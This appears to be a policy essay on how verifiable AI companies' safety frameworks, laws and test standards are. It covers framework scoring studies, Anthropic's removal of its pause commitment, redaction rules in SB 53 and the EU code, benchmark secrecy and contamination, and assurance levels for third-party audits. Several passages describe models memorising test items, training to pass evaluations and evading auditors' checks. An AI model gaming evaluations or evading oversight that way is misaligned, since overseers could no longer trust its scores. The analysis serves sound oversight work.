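The most important commitments often used discretionary language. xAI states that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable", so leaving a dangerous system running would not break this commitment. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks leave the final decision to the company's own leaders, and OpenAI's leaders may accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. Several companies also measure their risk against that of their competitors, so an outsider would need to know how dangerous the rival models are to check the decision.

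The companies also put off specifying safeguards for the most dangerous levels of capability until they need them. Anthropic's framework at the time described its security measures in detail for models at its second safety level but gave only broad outcomes for the third. Its first policy had left the fourth level undefined. OpenAI also gave only broad outcomes for its "High" and "Critical" levels, and G42 defined deployment safeguards for only three of its four levels. The delay may be unavoidable when nobody knows which safeguards will work, but it prevents readers from judging whether a company is prepared.

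Audit commitments varied the most. G42 scored 90% for promising annual external audits of its compliance with the framework. Anthropic scored 75% for a roughly annual review only of whether it had followed its procedures. OpenAI scored 50%; it requires outside checks of its security and safeguards but not of its adherence to the framework. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. All twelve scored 0% on a commitment not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish, so a reader of a favourable outside evaluation in a model report can't rule out that the company held back a worse one.

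### From a score to a company's practice

Stelling and colleagues graded companies' documents rather than their conduct, and they say so. A company may do more or less than it publishes. They deliberately excluded model cards and research papers, arguing that a framework is a standing commitment and that large companies publish far more material of other kinds. This makes the comparison fairer, but the grades reflect actual practice less closely. A company that described excellent tests only in its model cards would score badly.

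A high score can also overstate what a company does. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in model capabilities. They suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from the others, but also that companies with weaker models can promise more because they face less pressure to act on it. G42's 90% for external audits is evidence that it made a firm promise, but not that any audit took place.

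The scores still carry some information about practice. A company that has named a risk officer and written down her duties is probably more likely to have one than a company that has never mentioned the role. Staff can also quote a precise public promise when management wants to skip a step. A score of 8% is therefore a reason for concern, though the difference between 34% and 33% is not.

METR reviewed the same twelve companies without grading them. It lists nine elements that a framework might contain, such as capability thresholds or conditions for halting development, records which companies include each one, and quotes the relevant passages so that readers can judge the wording. By METR's count, all twelve have something on accountability, while the median governance score in the SaferAI study was 20%. The two results are compatible because METR counts an element as present even if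 the company has written only a single sentence of good intentions about it.

The two readings disagree more sharply on some points. METR counts Google DeepMind, but not xAI, among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' policies on putting development on hold and gave xAI 50% and Google DeepMind 10%. Part of the difference may come from the categories, because METR treats halting deployment as a separate element and credits xAI with it. Still, two careful teams disagreed about the same public documents, which is a reason to check the passages themselves before relying on either list.

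The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades whole companies in its *AI Safety Index*. In the July 2025 edition, which Stelling and colleagues describe, an expert panel judged companies on 33 indicators in six domains, including their lobbying, their support for technical safety research and the current harm from their products. The index reflects what companies do more closely than a reading of their frameworks does, but it relies more on the panel's judgement, and its grades are harder to trace to particular sentences. It also uses SaferAI's ratings for the part on frameworks, so a poor result in both is only one piece of evidence about a company's framework.

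Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, had earlier proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria with 21 indicators. Their criteria include whether a company is likely to comply with its framework and whether the framework would work if followed. They offered the rubric for others to use and did not grade the companies themselves.

All such scores go out of date. xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks while the SaferAI team was scoring them, and the team lowered several of their marks as a result. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, so the 34% in the table is for a version no longer in force.

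### The pause that went missing

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of what readers can detect from public text alone. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version, from September 2023, in which Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models were advancing faster than its ability to comply with the safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* likewise describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic's October 2024 revision restated the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

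Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and the unconditional commitment is gone. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do, and of the industry recommendations it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
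- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

If a careless competitor is close behind, neither situation applies, and Anthropic has not promised to wait.

Anthropic gives a collective action problem as its reason. The risk to society depends on all the leading developers. If one stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Separately, it dropped its detailed lists of required safeguards for future models because it found them too rigid.

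A reader could establish all of this from public documents. Anthropic keeps the old versions of the policy on its website with their effective dates. For most of the later versions it also links to a redline, a copy with the changes marked, but it lists none for version 3.0. The policy's change log describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to Anthropic's announcement for a summary. Anthropic did not hide the change, but readers had to compare the versions themselves or rely on other people's accounts. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's long public explanation with the unexplained edits at xAI and Google DeepMind.

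The same change log records that in March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to write the criteria for each safety level before training models at the level below. Anthropic said the commitment was needlessly complex because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. A reader waiting for the missing level 4 criteria could learn from this one-paragraph entry that the deadline for them no longer existed.

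Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replies in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the company could always revise the policy, and that the policy had always warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise. The policy did contain such a warning, at least in the version just before the rewrite. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause from that version under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor had developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. A careful reader in 2025 could have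 found this clause, but most people had heard only about the commitment to pause.

Comparing the versions shows that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and when. It does not show whether Anthropic would have paused under the old policy, or whether any model in development would have met the condition for pausing. The new version is in some ways easier to check. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with its assessment of the danger from its models and its reasons for going ahead, and outsiders can see if one is late. The old commitment was far stronger, but only Anthropic could have known whether its condition had been met.

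The rewrite also shows how little one promise counts toward a total score. In the SaferAI study, the policy on pausing makes up 20% of a group of criteria, which in turn makes up 65% of one of four equally weighted headings. Its share of the total is therefore 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25, or 3.25%. Anthropic had scored 50% on it, which added about 1.6 points to its total. Without those points, and with no other changes, Anthropic would fall just behind OpenAI. A full rescoring would give a different result, because Anthropic changed much else and might still earn some credit for its conditional promises. But someone who followed only the totals would have seen a drop of a point or two and could easily have missed the most discussed change to these frameworks so far.

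### A redacted version for the public and a fuller one for the regulator

A developer may have good reasons to withhold some details from the public. Those reasons are usually weaker for withholding them from a regulator, who can keep the details confidential and has the power to ask questions. Lawmakers have therefore tried to split disclosure between a redacted or summarised document for the public and a fuller one for officials.

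California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) emphasizes publication. Its central duty, as quoted by METR, is that a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The words "comply with" matter most here because they turn a voluntary promise into a legal one. Stelling and colleagues note that a violation can cost up to $1 million, though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

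SB 53 lets developers redact text to protect trade secrets, safety and security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so an unexplained edit of the kind that xAI and Google DeepMind made would now be harder to defend. The act does not require developers to routinely send the state their full frameworks, but large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so it should still exist if the attorney general, who enforces the act, seeks it.

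A reader also has to check that she has the right document. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it deals with SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so a breach of the policy, though embarrassing for the company, would not automatically be a breach of the law.

New York's legislature sided more with the regulator when it first passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Under that bill, a developer could redact its published safety protocol on grounds that included public safety, trade secrets and the privacy of employees or customers. The developer had to keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask to see the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. New York has since amended the act, which takes effect in January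 2027, to follow California's more closely, so the 2025 bill shows what its sponsors wanted but is not a reliable guide to the redaction rules that will apply.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest in separating what the regulator sees from what the public sees. Companies sign it voluntarily to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory gives the European Commission's AI Office its framework and model reports, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. It publishes summaries of these documents only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks. It may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would undermine its safeguards. The published summary of a model report must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment, but only at a high level. A model at least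 as safe as one already assessed may need no public summary. Unlike California's law, the code does not require companies to explain redactions to the public.

The code requires more of the full document than most companies' frameworks have provided. METR quotes a measure requiring signatories to define tiers of risk that "are measurable". If a signatory complies, the AI Office may find a measurable threshold in the full document where the public summary has only "meaningful uplift". The office could then apply it to the test results and reach a verdict. If the office announced that verdict, European citizens would have to take it on trust.

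The Californian public gets a redacted document with some explanation of the redactions, and the European public is guaranteed less. European officials have the whole text, while the state of California sees less by default. Neither arrangement lets the public check conformity to a withheld threshold, though California's at least lets people see where the threshold would have been.

Anthropic's own policy adds a third audience, outside reviewers. When a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, at least one reviewer will receive a nearly complete copy and publish comments on it, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. Reviewers must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to publish their concerns. This is close to the promise that was missing from all twelve frameworks in 2025. The weak point is that Anthropic's own leaders decide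 whether a model is highly capable and whether the redactions are significant, although its staff see the full report and can object. The policy's list of grounds for redaction is also open-ended.

### A checklist for a more checkable summary

A developer can do a good deal for outside readers without giving away a single test question:

- Date and number every version, keep the old ones online, and publish a marked-up comparison with each change, above all when the change is a complete rewrite.
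- State thresholds as numbers wherever the number itself is harmless, and name the measure. "Jailbreaks succeed in under 1% of attempts" is far easier to test than "robust safeguards", as long as the developer also explains what counts as an attempt.
- Write "will" and give the condition. Where managers need discretion, name the people who have it and promise to announce when they use it.
- Attach a publication to each procedure. Naver's three-monthly evaluations would become checkable if it undertook to post the date and result of each one.
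- List the models that the document covers, including any that only the developer's own staff can use.
- Mark each redaction in the place where it occurs, with the reason for it, and identify who has read the full text.
- Describe what outside evaluators had access to and how long they had, and let them publish without the developer's approval.
- Keep the complete version for a fixed number of years, so that a regulator or a court can later compare it with what the public was told.

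## Security, trade secrets and test gaming as reasons for secrecy

A scheme owner can have legitimate reasons for withholding part of a standard. Publication might help attackers, give competitors work they would otherwise have to pay for, or let developers train their systems to pass the test. Each reason applies only to some parts of the specification. For example, a good reason for hiding the test questions rarely justifies hiding the pass mark. Most of the reasons also stop applying over time.

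### Disclosure helps attackers

The security argument for secrecy holds only if three claims are true. The first is that attackers would learn something from the specification that they couldn't easily learn elsewhere. The second is that the owner can keep it secret for as long as it matters. The third is that the harm from helping attackers would outweigh the benefit of letting outside experts look for and report flaws.

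Cryptographers mostly reject this argument for encryption. An encryption system scrambles messages using a procedure, called the algorithm, and a secret value, called the key. Kerckhoffs's principle, which the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed for military ciphers in 1883, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can quickly change a stolen key, but if its safety depends on a secret algorithm, it has to replace every machine once the enemy captures one. Publishing the algorithm also gives experts a chance to attack it before anyone relies on it, although they may miss a flaw or never look.

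The radio standard TETRA shows what can happen when a standards body ignores the principle. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standardised it in 1995, and police forces and emergency services in more than 100 countries use it. Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* explains that the text of the standard was public but the encryption algorithms were not. Only radio manufacturers and others who signed a strict non-disclosure agreement could see them.

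Midnight Blue, a Dutch security consultancy, recovered several of the algorithms by reverse-engineering an ordinary commercial radio. In 2023 it reported five vulnerabilities, including a weakness in one algorithm that its researchers call a backdoor. ETSI could not keep the secret because every radio sold contained a copy of it. Three researchers with a grant from a non-profit foundation extracted it, and an intelligence agency with a larger budget could have done the same without telling anyone.

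The secrecy also kept out researchers who might have helped find flaws. Midnight Blue says that TETRA had gone more than 20 years without in-depth public security research. The manufacturers could have looked for flaws, but their agreements would have made it hard to discuss the details with outsiders.

ETSI (2023) responded in July that it knew of no attacks on working networks, that software patches were available, and that it had released a new set of algorithms in October 2022. Secrecy may well have deterred some attackers. But someone who only listens to a radio network leaves few traces, so the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that there were none.

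At first ETSI kept the new algorithms secret too. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, called the whole idea of secret encryption algorithms "crazy" in Zero Day's *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms*. In November, ETSI (2023) announced that it would publish the algorithms and invited academics to review them. It gave the usual argument for openness, that public scrutiny lets experts find and deal with flaws before a system is widely used. According to Zero Day's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms*, the decision covered all seven algorithms, old and new. Outside cryptographers have since begun to analyze them, starting with TEA-3 in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*.

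ETSI had also recommended end-to-end encryption, an additional layer for sensitive users, as protection against the weakest algorithm. Users who followed this advice added a second secret design to the first. Another industry body defines the end-to-end layer, and Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* reports that it, too, was typically available only under highly restrictive non-disclosure agreements. Midnight Blue obtained and reverse-engineered the design, and iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* describes the new flaws it found.

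TETRA is one case, but Midnight Blue lists several other telecommunications standards, including GSM for mobile phones, whose secret algorithms turned out to be weak. These cases show that secrecy can hide serious flaws for decades from the people who depend on a system. They don't show how often secrecy works, because a secret algorithm that nobody has recovered can't appear on the list.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

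The test questions in an AI safety standard are the closest thing it has to a cryptographic key. The standard's owner can publish the requirements, method, scoring rule and pass mark, and the test will still be hard to cheat on as long as developers can't predict the questions. If the questions leak, the owner can write new ones, but a good question may take an expert days to write, whereas a computer can generate a new key in a fraction of a second. Owners therefore have to reuse their questions and keep them secret for much longer than an army uses the same key.

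The analogy fails altogether for test items that contain hazardous knowledge. If a standard tests whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, publishing a question about how to rescue a failed laboratory step, along with the correct answer, could teach an attacker what to do. The harm from publishing a flaw in a cipher largely ends once users replace the cipher, but nobody can change the biology that a weapon relies on. There may therefore be a case for withholding such an item indefinitely, or at least until the information becomes common knowledge in some other way.

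Many safety prompts fall outside this exception because they ask for dangerous information without containing any. For example, AILuminate's request for bomb-making instructions doesn't explain how to make a bomb. The dangerous material is usually in the answer key, or in the responses of a model that fails the test. Publishing the rule for combining the results, or a requirement that the model must not raise a novice's success rate by more than five percentage points, isn't dangerous either.

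Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards are harder to classify. They contain no recipe, but anyone who reads a working one can use it. ETSI could at least offer users new algorithms, but an AI developer may not know how to stop a particular kind of attack completely. Software researchers often give the manufacturer time to repair a flaw before they publish it, and the owner of a test could do the same. The owner would need to set a publication date, because otherwise a developer could keep its failures secret by never repairing them.

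A detailed test method can also help attackers a little, because they can concentrate on the kinds of attack that the test leaves out. However, they can try those attacks on the product without reading any standard. Outside experts need to know which attacks the test covers to judge whether the standard is adequate. A safety test that works only while nobody knows what kinds of misuse it covers has the weakness that Kerckhoffs warned about.

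### Disclosure gives away commercial secrets

The commercial argument is that a specification is valuable because competitors don't have it, that publication would destroy this value, and that nobody would then pay for good tests. (Income from selling copies of a standard is a separate reason for charging for the text.)

Some parts of a specification do have this kind of value, above all the test items. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), the research organisation Epoch AI developed the mathematics benchmark of that name with more than 60 mathematicians, and its problems typically take specialists hours or days to solve. A rival that received the problems for free would save a great deal of money. The other parts are less valuable. Choosing a pass mark of 83 rather than 80 costs little, and a determined competitor can usually find out what the requirements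 are, because certifiers have to explain them to every client.

A specification can also keep its value after it is published. Copyright can prevent rivals from reprinting the text. HITRUST publishes much of its AI scheme and still sells certificates, presumably because customers are paying for its name and its examination. But rivals can still write their own version of the same idea, so the inventor of a new test method does lose something by publishing it. That loss may justify keeping the method secret for a year or two, but it's a poor reason for never letting the public know how a safety test works.

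Developers' trade secrets, such as how they built a model and what data they trained it on, are part of the evidence that an assessor examines. A standard that applies to many companies is unlikely to contain any one company's secrets, so the secrecy of the evidence is no reason to withhold the standard. A developer's own frontier safety framework is different because it may describe the company's internal security, which is one reason California allows redactions.

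The claim that nobody would pay for good tests without secrecy is harder to answer, because somebody has to pay for them. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see them and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch planned to hold back. Epoch may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Secrecy therefore kept the test from the public and OpenAI's competitors, while OpenAI, whose models Epoch was also testing, had most of the answers.

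OpenAI's involvement was also confidential. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it, and received that permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. According to The Decoder, the mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work. Hiding the sponsor's name did nothing to protect the problems. Epoch has since admitted that it should have been more open, and promised to tell contributors about funding and access in advance.

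Epoch AI has also tried to recover its costs more fairly by selling access to the programs that check proposed solutions to a newer *FrontierMath* collection of unsolved problems. It promises to grant access uniformly and never exclusively. The public still can't inspect the programs, but no single developer gets an advantage.

The commercial case for secrecy weakens as a test ages. Nobody will pay much for questions the owner has stopped using, so the owner could publish them and lose little money.

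### Disclosure lets developers train to the test

According to the gaming argument, published test items end up in the training data of AI models. A model trained on the items scores higher without being any better at what the test is supposed to measure. Keeping the items secret prevents this.

A developer that trains its chatbot to meet a published *requirement*, however, is doing what the standard's author wanted. If the requirement is to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, the public gains when the chatbot learns to refuse them. The problem arises when it learns to refuse only the 12,000 requests on the test. Test gaming is therefore a reason to keep the items and their answers secret, and perhaps the software that marks the responses, since a developer with unlimited access could learn to phrase harmful answers in a way that the software accepts. It isn't a reason to withhold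 the scope, requirements or pass mark. A developer may also exploit a bad scoring rule, for example by neglecting a few requirements because failing them barely lowers an average score, but the remedy is to correct the rule.

SWE-bench Verified provides good evidence that models learn published test items. The benchmark measures how well AI models fix software bugs. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source projects, and a model passes if its fix satisfies automated tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI selected the 500 problems in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three software engineers.

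OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether models from three developers had already seen the benchmark's problems. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description and solution of each problem and let it question the model being tested for up to 15 turns, looking for details that the model could only have remembered. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

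OpenAI also asked engineers to examine 138 problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct repairs. For example, one test requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

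The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems in this audit, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The rate can't be extended to the other 362 because the audit looked at failures, and a faulty test that rejects correct answers makes a problem more likely to be among them.

Memorisation and faulty tests also made each other worse. When a test requires a detail that the description leaves out, the easiest way to pass is to have memorised the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. A rising score could therefore mean that models had memorised more.

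Hiding the 500 problems would not have solved all of this, because secrecy protects test items only if they are new. The software projects were public before anyone made a benchmark out of them, so a model could have learned the repairs without seeing the test.

### A public test and a mostly private one

FrontierMath's problems were new, and Epoch kept nearly all of them private. They contained a great many errors anyway.

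In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every FrontierMath problem, and that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about one in 20. Epoch AI later said that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the June revision, in which Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42%.

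| | SWE-bench Verified | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | All 500 problems, with solutions and tests | 12 of the 338 remaining problems |
| Checks before release | Three engineers per problem | Expert review; second review of a sample |
| Faults found in 2026 | 59.4% of 138 problems that a model often failed | 42% of all 350 problems |
| Who found them | OpenAI, which had selected the problems | Epoch AI, which had produced the benchmark |
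| Who else could have | Anyone with the skill and time | OpenAI, for the problems it could see; contributors, for their own |

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI looked only at problems that a model often failed, while Epoch's figure covers the full set. Both cases show that expert review before release can miss many errors. Unless Epoch's later problems were much worse than its early ones, or it counted errors differently in 2026, the reviewers who found one error in 20 problems missed most of the errors.

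The cases only partly support the idea that publication exposes errors, because someone still has to do the work of finding them. Anyone could have audited SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch did. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now rates the benchmark "Flawed". But OpenAI's own audit came 18 months after the benchmark's release and took several rounds of expert labour. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and reported results on its public part. It later audited that benchmark too and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

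Outsiders had to wait for Epoch to review FrontierMath. Epoch did so and published the result, even though it was embarrassing. A company that sells certificates would have a stronger motive to avoid such a review, because it might have to tell customers that they had passed or failed by mistake. Outsiders also can't easily check for memorisation of a private test. OpenAI's check required the problems and solutions, to compare with what the models had memorised.

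Errors in a hidden test matter more if the test has a pass mark. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the correction, reports that the models' ranking stayed much the same but scores rose across the board. On the hardest problems, GPT-5.5's score went from about 35% to 72.5%. The two figures come from different occasions, so the correction may not explain the whole rise. But if a safety standard had classed models scoring above 50% as dangerous, GPT-5.5 would have counted as safe on the faulty version. A regulator relying on that threshold would have been misled far more than a buyer comparing two models.

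### Partial disclosure

Scheme owners can publish part of a standard and keep the rest secret. They can publish the requirements and keep the test items private, release samples, replace the items regularly, publish old items, or show the private ones to outside reviewers. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs a series of tests called ARC-AGI, combines most of these methods. Its tests measure reasoning rather than safety, but it also has to keep them both secret and credible.

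In the first two versions, a task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The third version uses small games without instructions. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* sets out who may see which tasks:

- Anyone can download the public tasks and use them for research and practice.
- The foundation uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models. It requires the companies to agree that they will not keep the data, but accepts that some tasks may leak over time.
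- The private tasks are for the leaderboard of the foundation's competition, and only a few trusted parties have access.

The semi-private set exists because anyone testing a commercial AI model that runs on the developer's computers has to send the questions there. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, but the tester can't see whether the developer complies. The foundation could avoid this problem only if the developer handed over the model, which most commercial developers are unwilling to do.

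The foundation's solution is to publish nearly everything except the hidden tasks. The testing software is open source, and anyone can run it on the public tasks. Outsiders can find faults in the method and get a good idea of what the hidden tasks are like. But they have to trust the foundation on the official scores, which they can't reproduce, and on the hidden tasks, which they can't check for mistakes. They are in much the same position with AILuminate.

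### How useful a public sample is

The more closely a sample resembles the hidden items, the more useful it is to outsiders, but also to developers who want to train for the test. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how developers can do this without seeing any hidden tasks. A developer asks a model to invent more tasks like the public ones, has it solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the model has covered so many possible tasks that the hidden ones are no longer new to it.

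The foundation believes something like this has happened with its first two tests, deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a response in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC-AGI's colours, even though the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC-AGI material. It doesn't show how much that training raised the score, since the model could have learned the colours from the public tasks alone.

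The foundation concludes that designers should make hidden tasks substantially different from public ones. This makes the hidden test harder to game, but it also makes the public tasks a poorer guide to the hidden ones. Similarly, an outsider who found no errors in FrontierMath's 12 public problems would learn little about the rest unless Epoch had chosen the 12 at random. An owner will also naturally check problems with extra care before publishing them.

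Comparing a model's scores on public and semi-private tasks can reveal some kinds of cheating. In ARC-AGI-2, the two sets are similarly difficult, and the ARC Prize Foundation accepts a new score from an outside submission only if the two results are within three percentage points. A model that had memorised the public tasks would probably do much worse on the semi-private ones. But a model that had trained on millions of similar tasks might do equally well on both, so the comparison would not catch it.

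### Replacing, releasing and reviewing the items

The foundation releases a new version of its test roughly once a year, partly so that leaked tasks lose their value. For a safety standard, regular replacement would limit leaks and memorisation, but the owner would have to show that each new set was as hard as the last. Otherwise a chatbot that failed one year could pass the next without having changed. New items are also expensive. For the third ARC-AGI test, the foundation set up its own game studio, which had to check that each game was new, that people could solve it and that random moves would not win the later levels.

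The owner of a test can publish old items once it has replaced them. The ARC Prize Foundation did this on a small scale in a trial competition, with three public games for practice and three private ones that it promised to release after entries closed. Delayed release largely answers the gaming argument, because training on a test that is no longer used does no harm, and it removes most of the commercial argument. Outsiders could also check past verdicts. If they found that 42% of last year's questions had errors, the owner could rescore the systems it had certified, but hospitals and other customers would have relied on those certificates in the meantime. A scheme that replaced its items every year and promptly published the old ones would limit that period to about a year, unless some items were too hazardous to publish.

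Private checking can start earlier. For the second ARC-AGI test, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and that the foundation kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. A task with a wrong official answer would probably have failed this check, and the foundation didn't have to publish anything to run it. The method relies on puzzles that ordinary people can solve in a few minutes, so Epoch could not have used it for problems that take specialists days.

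The foundation also has an outside panel of three academics who review its scoring, data security and publication rules. Their review is deliberately high-level and does not cover every result, so they can spot a bad policy more easily than a bad question. Reviewers would need to work through the private questions and answers to find the bad ones, as Epoch eventually did with FrontierMath.

Of these checks on the test items themselves, only outside review is possible when the items are hazardous. The owner can publish the requirements and the pass mark, but it can't safely release sample items or last year's questions. If an answer key about dangerous biology contains a mistake, only people the owner allows to read the key can find it. Those reviewers need expert knowledge, plenty of time, and permission to say publicly that the test is wrong, even if they can't reveal why.

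## Third-party audit in place of publication

Brundage and colleagues argue that many details about the most capable AI systems should stay confidential and would take an expert to interpret anyway. They therefore want an independent auditor to examine those details and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust. Financial audits work similarly. Investors rarely see a company's ledgers, so they rely on an accountant who examines them and signs an opinion on the published accounts.

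For a closed standard, the argument would be that the public doesn't need to read the specification as long as the auditor:

- sees all of it;
- knows how to apply it;
- is independent of the developer and the scheme owner;
- has enough access to the system and the company behind it;
- reports truthfully what it finds.

If all five conditions hold, a report that a system conforms is good evidence that it does. If one of them fails, the report may be wrong, and readers are unlikely to notice. A reader who doubts the result can't repeat the test herself, as she could under an open standard. She needs another auditor, and the scheme owner may decide who can act as one.

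### Checking conformity and judging the standard

An auditor who has read the full specification can answer questions that outsiders can't. In the earlier worked example, outsiders couldn't tell whether the invented chatbot stayed under the 1% limit because they didn't know the mix of prompts. An auditor who reads that 5% of the prompts are adversarial can work out that the chatbot stays under the limit and report a pass.

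The same auditor might think that 5% is far too low for a chatbot that strangers will try to trick. But a client paying for a conformity check hasn't asked for that opinion, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid the auditor from publishing it. Patients would then hear that the chatbot had passed, but not that the only outsider to read the test thought it was too easy.

Brundage and colleagues call for frontier AI auditing, in which third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information rigorously verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. These standards include the company's own policies, the law and industry best practice. However, they acknowledge that nobody has agreed on sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI, and that existing laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy without setting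 many requirements for its content. If a company's policy is weak, an auditor may well find that the company conforms to it.

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and criteria for success. A good auditor could then go beyond a weak standard, but the auditor's own criteria could become a new closed standard. They say that other auditors with the unredacted report should be able to reproduce the key steps, except for techniques unique to one auditor.

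### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor can establish depends heavily on access. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor still has to assume | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | The company's statements are true | $300,000–$600,000 |
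| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals; safety documents, sample logs and incident records; interviews with staff | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | All models, including their internals; training data; company decisions as they happen | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
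| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor might spend three weeks trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack. It can then report that it found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel attacks. It has to rely on what the company tells it about most other matters, so it wouldn't know about a more dangerous model that the company had failed to mention.

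An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads the records of release decisions, and asks staff how they make such decisions in practice. It also checks that the model it tested is the one customers use. These checks can expose sloppy work or a company that reported only its best results, but they are unlikely to expose a hidden system or a well-organised fraud.

At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years and may look at anything. The auditor tracks the company's use of computing power, so a large secret training run should show up as unexplained use. Someone other than the company has to pay the auditor.

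AAL-4 is meant for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. Several independently chosen teams inspect the company, whistleblowers can earn rewards, and secure hardware helps show that nobody has altered the records. Brundage and colleagues model this level of suspicion on arms control, and suggest that AAL-4 might one day help verify an AI agreement between the United States and China.

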